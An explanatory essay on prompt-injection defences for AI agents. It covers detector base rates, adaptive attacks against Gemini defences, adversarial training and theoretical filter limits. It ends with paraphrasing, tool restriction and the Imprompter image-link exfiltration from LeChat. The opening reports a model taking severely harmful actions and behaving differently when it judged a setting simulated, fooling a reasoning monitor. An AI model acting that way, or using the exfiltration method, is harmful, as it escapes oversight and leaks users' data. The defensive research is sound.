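A model that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, so that a dangerous string looks harmless, or it might take risks that it would avoid in real use. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

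What a model writes about its surroundings isn't a reliable guide to how those surroundings affect it. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also cites results in Mythos 5's system card, its published report on the model, as evidence that models don't always write down everything they think. A model may have recognised a test even if the log of its trial run never mentions one.

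The reviewer can make the trial more realistic by replaying a recorded conversation, changing only the private details and keeping the usual delay before each tool's reply. To check this, the reviewer can compare how the copy and the real agent handle ordinary emails. If the copy asks for confirmation much more often, for instance, it is probably reacting to the test environment. But the comparison can't include the suspicious string, because that would mean running it on the real agent.

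The logs may also mislead an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that looks for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning, and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. The attempted tool calls are better evidence, since an attempt to email a stranger appears in the log whatever reason the model gives for it.

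## Choosing what to do when the effect is still unknown

A reviewer who has scored a string, translated it and run it a few hundred times may still not know what it would do in real use. Someone still has to decide whether the agent may read the document that contains it. That decision depends on how likely the string is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Why most alarms are false

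Take again the example in which 1 input in 10,000 is harmful and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of its alarms that are correct is

πD / [πD + (1 − π)F],

where π is the share of inputs that are harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. With these numbers it is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%. For every harmful input the check flags, it also flags about 111 ordinary ones.

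The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the check, the odds that an input is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by D/F, which is 90 here, so they become about 1 to 111. Perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%.

If the operator discards everything the check flags, they lose 111 ordinary documents for every harmful one they stop. That is worthwhile only if a harmful document does more than 111 times as much damage, on average, as losing an ordinary one. The average includes harmful strings that don't work, so if only one in four would have succeeded, a successful attack has to do more than 444 times as much damage as losing an ordinary document. An attack on an agent that can make payments may well do that much damage, but an attack on one that summarises newsletters almost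 certainly wouldn't. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify milder responses, such as processing the document with the email tool switched off.

The starting odds that a prompt is harmful also vary with its source. If 1 in 100 garbled prompts advertised on a website were harmful, 48% of the ones the same alarm flagged would be harmful.

### Adding another check

With the same rates, a filter that screens 100,000 documents flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 1,000 others. If the operator passes all the flagged documents to a classifier with the same two error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, the classifier flags on average 8.1 of the nine harmful documents and 10 of the 1,000 ordinary ones. About 45% of the remaining alarms are then correct, but two harmful documents in ten get through instead of one.

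In practice the mistakes are often related. A classifier that reacts to odd-looking text, as a perplexity filter does, will tend to be wrong about the same documents. If it flagged half of the 1,000 ordinary documents that the filter had flagged, only 1.6% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic could still be 1%, so the operator has to measure that rate on the documents the filter flags.

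If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, the operator also gains less by raising an alarm whenever either one flags a document. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful documents would together miss only 1% if their misses were unrelated. But if both depend on the text looking strange, a readable injection will get past both, and the pair will miss nearly as much as one check alone. The false-positive rate will also rise to as much as 2%.

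It therefore makes sense to combine checks that use different kinds of evidence. For example, a perplexity filter uses only the suspicious text, while a check on whether the agent's next action fits the user's request needn't use that text at all.

Trial runs also provide evidence, but they can take a lot of compute. Running each of the 1,009 flagged documents 300 times would take about 300,000 runs, three times as many as processing the whole day's documents once. Running each one ten times would take about 10,000. If a string works one time in five, ten runs have an 89% chance of showing its effect at least once, so a short trial can still catch the most reliable strings.

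### Defences before and after attackers adapt

These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but an attacker can lower it. Suppose the attacker changes their strings and the rate drops from 90% to 30%. Alarms fall from about 1,009 to about 1,003, which no operator would notice, while the number of harmful documents that get through rises from one to seven.

Shi and colleagues measured how much protection various defences lose in this way. In their main comparison, a user mentions a passport number to Gemini 2.0 Flash and then asks for a summary of a meeting invitation. The attacker has shared the calendar event with an injection in it, meant to make Gemini copy the passport number into the event's description. The attacker doesn't know the number or the rest of the conversation, so a single injection has to work across many conversations.

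Besides the perplexity filter, the team tested seven defences. The table gives the success rate of the best injection on conversations that the attackers hadn't used in their search. The static injections come from a search on Gemini without the defence, and the adaptive ones from a search with it. The garbled injections come from Beam Search, and the readable ones from Actor Critic or TAP, whichever did better.

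| Defence | Garbled, static | Garbled, adaptive | Readable, static | Readable, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | – | 100% | – |
| Explanation and examples of injections in the prompt | 34.4% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marker tokens throughout the retrieved text | 13.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrase of the retrieved text | 17.6% | 4.8% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini judges whether there was an injection | 21.2% | 66.2% | 44.2% | 54.6% |
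| Another model compares the reply with the retrieved text | 0.4% | 14.8% | 68.2% | 10.8% |
| Warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private data | 0.2% | 0% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Another model compares the reply with the user's request | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive injections did at least as well as static ones in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack method, counting the perplexity filter as a defence. Marker tokens look like a good defence against garbled injections only if the attackers don't adapt. When they do, the injections' success rate rises from 13% to 65%.

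In the other eight combinations, two of them with the perplexity filter, the adaptive injections worked less often than the static ones. An attacker can still use the static ones, so the higher of the two success rates is the better guide. By that measure, the best injection against each defence in the top five rows worked about two-thirds of the time or more. The best injection worked 10.8% of the time against the warning and 3.0% of the time against the comparison with the user's request.

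Neither of those defences involves working out what the injection means. The warning forbids the harmful outcome whatever the retrieved text contains. The model that compares the agent's actions with the user's request is never given the retrieved text, so it doesn't matter whether that text is readable. If a user asks for a summary and the agent tries to change a calendar entry, something is probably wrong.

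Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences have limits. A blanket warning interferes when users want an agent to share their private data with people they trust. The comparison fails when the attacker's aim resembles the user's. If someone asks an agent to forward work emails to another account, an injection that changes the destination still produces a plausible request to forward emails. The comparison may also flag legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request, and the team did not measure how often. All the tests involved one extra tool call, and the team suspects that both defences would do worse in longer tasks.

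One of the other defences, a model that judged the retrieved text and the reply together, raised many false alarms. In earlier tests, it flagged 31% of harmless emails with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This was probably largely because the harmless emails were spam and the judge was built to recognise content that breaks safety policies. When Gemini itself was the judge, the rates were 2% for Pro and zero for Flash. But if 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with a 2% false-positive rate would be correct in only 0.5% of its alarms, even if it caught every harmful input.

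Results for one model may not hold for the next. In an email version of the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the explanation and examples of injections cut the success rate of the best garbled injection from 99.4% to 8.8%. In the calendar version on Gemini 2.0, the success rate with this defence was still 34.4%, even before the attackers had adapted.

Adapting an attack is also cheap. Finding a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10. Some adaptive searches took many more queries than others, but none appears to have cost enough to deter a criminal trying to steal passport numbers.

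### Training the model on attacks

An operator who can't filter out every injection would like the model to ignore the ones that get through. To train Gemini 2.5 to do this, Google DeepMind paired injections that had worked with replies that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected order. It trained the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. The examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests measure whether the training carries over to a tool that wasn't in the examples.

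The attackers then searched for new injections against each model. The table shows the success rate of the best one.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (garbled) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| TAP (readable) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

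The average fall is 47 percentage points, but the falls vary widely. Garbled injections almost stopped working, even with the unfamiliar tool, while the best readable injection still worked 94.6% of the time with that tool. The two models differed in general ability as well as training. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more responsive to readable orders, which would have offset some of the benefit of training.

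A static test would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer. Across 1,799 prompts, injections built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

The near-disappearance of garbled attacks also calls for some caution, because the same three search methods produced both the training examples and the test attacks. The results therefore don't show how the model would respond to strings from a different search. Unlike a fully garbled prompt, the garbled injections also contained a plain-English order that the model could learn to ignore. Both Gemini models date from 2025 or earlier, and Google has since replaced them.

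The training examples seem to matter a great deal. In 2023, Jain and colleagues added human-written harmful requests to the training of a small model called Alpaca, because generating GCG suffixes during training would have taken too much computation. Afterwards, Alpaca complied with 89% of plain harmful requests, down from 95%, but requests with a GCG suffix still succeeded 95% of the time.

Training and external defences can reinforce each other. In the calendar test, the best TAP injection worked 94.6% of the time against the trained model alone and 10.8% of the time against the older model, Gemini 2.0, with the warning. Adding the warning to the trained model cut the rate to 6.2%. If the two defences had failed independently, the expected rate would have been 0.946 × 0.108, or 10.2%. This comparison is rough because the 10.8% comes from the older model, but it shows no sign that the two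 defences fail on the same inputs.

### What theory rules out

More training and better filters would improve these numbers, but two theoretical results limit what any filter can guarantee.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that judging a model's output by its meaning can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish. A model that follows instructions can work through the steps of a program, so a prompt could tell an agent to do this and email a stranger when the program finishes. A check that could always predict whether the agent would send the email could also tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

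This argument assumes a model with unlimited time and memory. Real models can take in only a limited amount of text, and an operator can cap the length of the reply. If the reply is capped and the sampling and surroundings are fixed, anyone can find out what the model does by running it, so the argument doesn't rule out trial runs. It also doesn't rule out checks that are sometimes wrong, or checks that reject whatever they can't settle.

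Glukhov and colleagues add a more practical argument. Someone can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, get an answer to each and assemble the answers. A filter that checks each reply separately won't block any of them.

The other result covers models with limited time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that has less computing power than the model it protects. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can lock a message in a puzzle that takes a certain minimum amount of work to open and looks the same from outside whatever the message is. If the model can do that much work but the filter can't, the model can read an instruction that the filter can't. The filter then has to let all such puzzles through or block them all.

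Ball and colleagues prove that for some models no efficient filter works. They don't prove that every chatbot in use is vulnerable, and their argument isn't evidence that GCG strings behave like locked puzzles. An operator can often reasonably block all puzzles, since few people need to send one to a company's email agent. The operator can also give the filter as much computing power as the model, which in effect means doing a trial run, or wait until the model has solved the puzzle and check what it tries to do next. Ball and colleagues show that filtering outputs can be intractable too, but the operator can check whether an email's recipient is on an approved list without interpreting the email.

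### Refusing or rewriting the text

Several responses don't depend on knowing what the string does. The simplest is to refuse to process the document. This matters little if an agent skips one web page in fifty, but a chatbot that rejects a user's own question is not doing what it is for. The chatbot can instead ask the user to rephrase the question. A user with a genuine question can do this easily, but rewording a GCG string will probably destroy its effect.

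Another option is to give the model only a paraphrase of the prompt. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite harmful requests together with their GCG suffixes, then gave the paraphrases to three small models.

| Model | Success with no suffix | Success with a suffix | Success with a suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

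Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes returned an apology instead of a paraphrase of the harmful request.

This protection makes the model's responses to ordinary users worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrases were also limited to 100 tokens, far too few for a long email or a piece of code.

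How much paraphrasing lowers the quality of a model's output seems to depend on the task. When Shi and colleagues had a model paraphrase emails before Gemini 1.5 summarised them, an automatic score for the quality of the summaries did not fall. They warn that paraphrasing might do more harm when prompts are complicated and contain many details. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is ready, whereas a classifier can run at the same time as the main model.

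The Gemini results confirm that paraphrasing is much less effective against readable attacks than garbled ones. After paraphrasing, the best readable injection succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the best garbled one. Paraphrasing would probably also stop a harmless garbled prompt from improving a model's answers, because it doesn't preserve the exact tokens.

An attacker may also be able to get a garbled string through the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues showed that, with full access to the paraphrasing model, they could make it reproduce a ten-token string exactly. They expect this to be much harder when the attacker doesn't know which model does the paraphrasing, so an operator has a reason to keep that secret.

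Retokenisation is a milder change. It leaves the text as it is but splits some tokens into smaller ones, so the model might read "studying" as "study" and "ing". Models cope fairly well with this in ordinary text, probably because misspellings in their training data produced similar fragments. A GCG string depends on an exact sequence of tokens, so it is more likely to stop working.

Jain and colleagues got the best results when they randomly dropped 40% of the steps that normally merge small pieces of text into larger tokens. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. It rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon, which already complied with 78% of plain harmful requests. AlpacaEval scores fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

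On Vicuna, retokenisation gave much less protection than paraphrasing, and it raised the model's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest this happened because Vicuna's safety training had covered only normally tokenised requests. An operator who reaches a model only through another company's service usually can't use retokenisation, because that company controls how the text becomes tokens.

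### Restricting what the model can do

The remaining option is to let the model read the string but make sure it can't do much harm. Mistral did this in 2024, after *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported an unreadable prompt that stole personal data from users of the company's LeChat assistant.

In their example, a job applicant looks for a prompt to polish a cover letter and finds a garbled one online. The applicant pastes it into LeChat along with the letter and gets a reply that looks empty. The reply actually contains a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the applicant's personal details in the link's address. When the applicant's browser tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker. The image is a single transparent pixel, so the applicant sees nothing.

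Fu and colleagues found the prompt by running an extended version of GCG on an open Mistral model similar to the one behind LeChat. They then tested the prompt on LeChat, once in each of 25 conversations about topics such as job applications and visas. LeChat wrote a working link every time. Personal data made up 70.4% of the terms in the links, and the links included 41.2% of all the personal data in the conversations. Each conversation contained 7.4 personal details on average, so a typical leak would have exposed about three.

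The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80%. This appears to come from the tests on the open model, where 79.8% of the extracted terms were personal data. It is not the share of conversations that leaked something.

A plain-English prompt with the same aim produced a working link in only 44% of the LeChat conversations. When it worked, it picked out personal data at least as well as the prompt found by search, so the search mainly improved how reliably LeChat wrote the link.

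Tests on a second product, ChatGLM, show that the effect was hard to predict even for the people who built the prompts. On the open version of the model, one prompt captured 22% of the personal data and another captured 16.8%. On the product, the first prompt still produced a link 96% of the time but captured no data, while the second captured 63%. Fu and colleagues suspect that the product ran a larger and quite different model.

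They write that the only way to find out what such a prompt does is to try it. They also admit that the LeChat prompt seems to hint at its purpose once the reader knows what that is. Willison (2024) reproduces a related prompt in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details*. It contains a web address, a fragment about an image and the word "keywords". Someone who knew about leaks through image links might well have been suspicious, but a job applicant probably wouldn't have been.

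Comparing the agent's action with the user's request would have been difficult in this case, because the request was the gibberish the user had pasted in. A perplexity filter would probably have caught the prompt, which had a perplexity of about 7,500 on a model where ordinary text has less than 10.

Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the problem on 9 September 2024. Four days later, Mistral stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside sites, and the researchers confirmed that the leak no longer worked. The prompt might still have made the model write the link, but the browser would no longer load the image, so nobody had to decode the prompt or build a detector for others like it. The change also prevents leaks through image links from readable prompts and from garbled ones that nobody has found yet. Willison argues that every chat interface should have this restriction.

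A restriction of this kind closes only one route for passing data to a stranger. If the assistant can also open web pages or send email, an operator has to find and restrict each of its other routes. Fu and colleagues doubt that restricting tools is a good long-term answer, because an agent's usefulness comes from its tools. That is a fair objection to removing tools altogether, but most LeChat users would lose little without outside images. An operator can also choose an intermediate option, such as having the agent ask the user to confirm before it sends anything to a new address. Shi and colleagues recommend combining a trained model with designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted part of the system.

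A more recent leak shows what can happen when such a route is left open. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported in August that xAI's assistant was still leaking users' chats and personal information two months after xAI had learned of the problem. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) credits the discovery to Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, Utevsky said that the leak doesn't work on Google's Gemini chatbot because the tool Gemini uses to run Python code can't reach outside websites. Adversa did get Gemini to write material that its safety filters would normally block, since cutting off a tool's internet access doesn't limit what the model tells its user.
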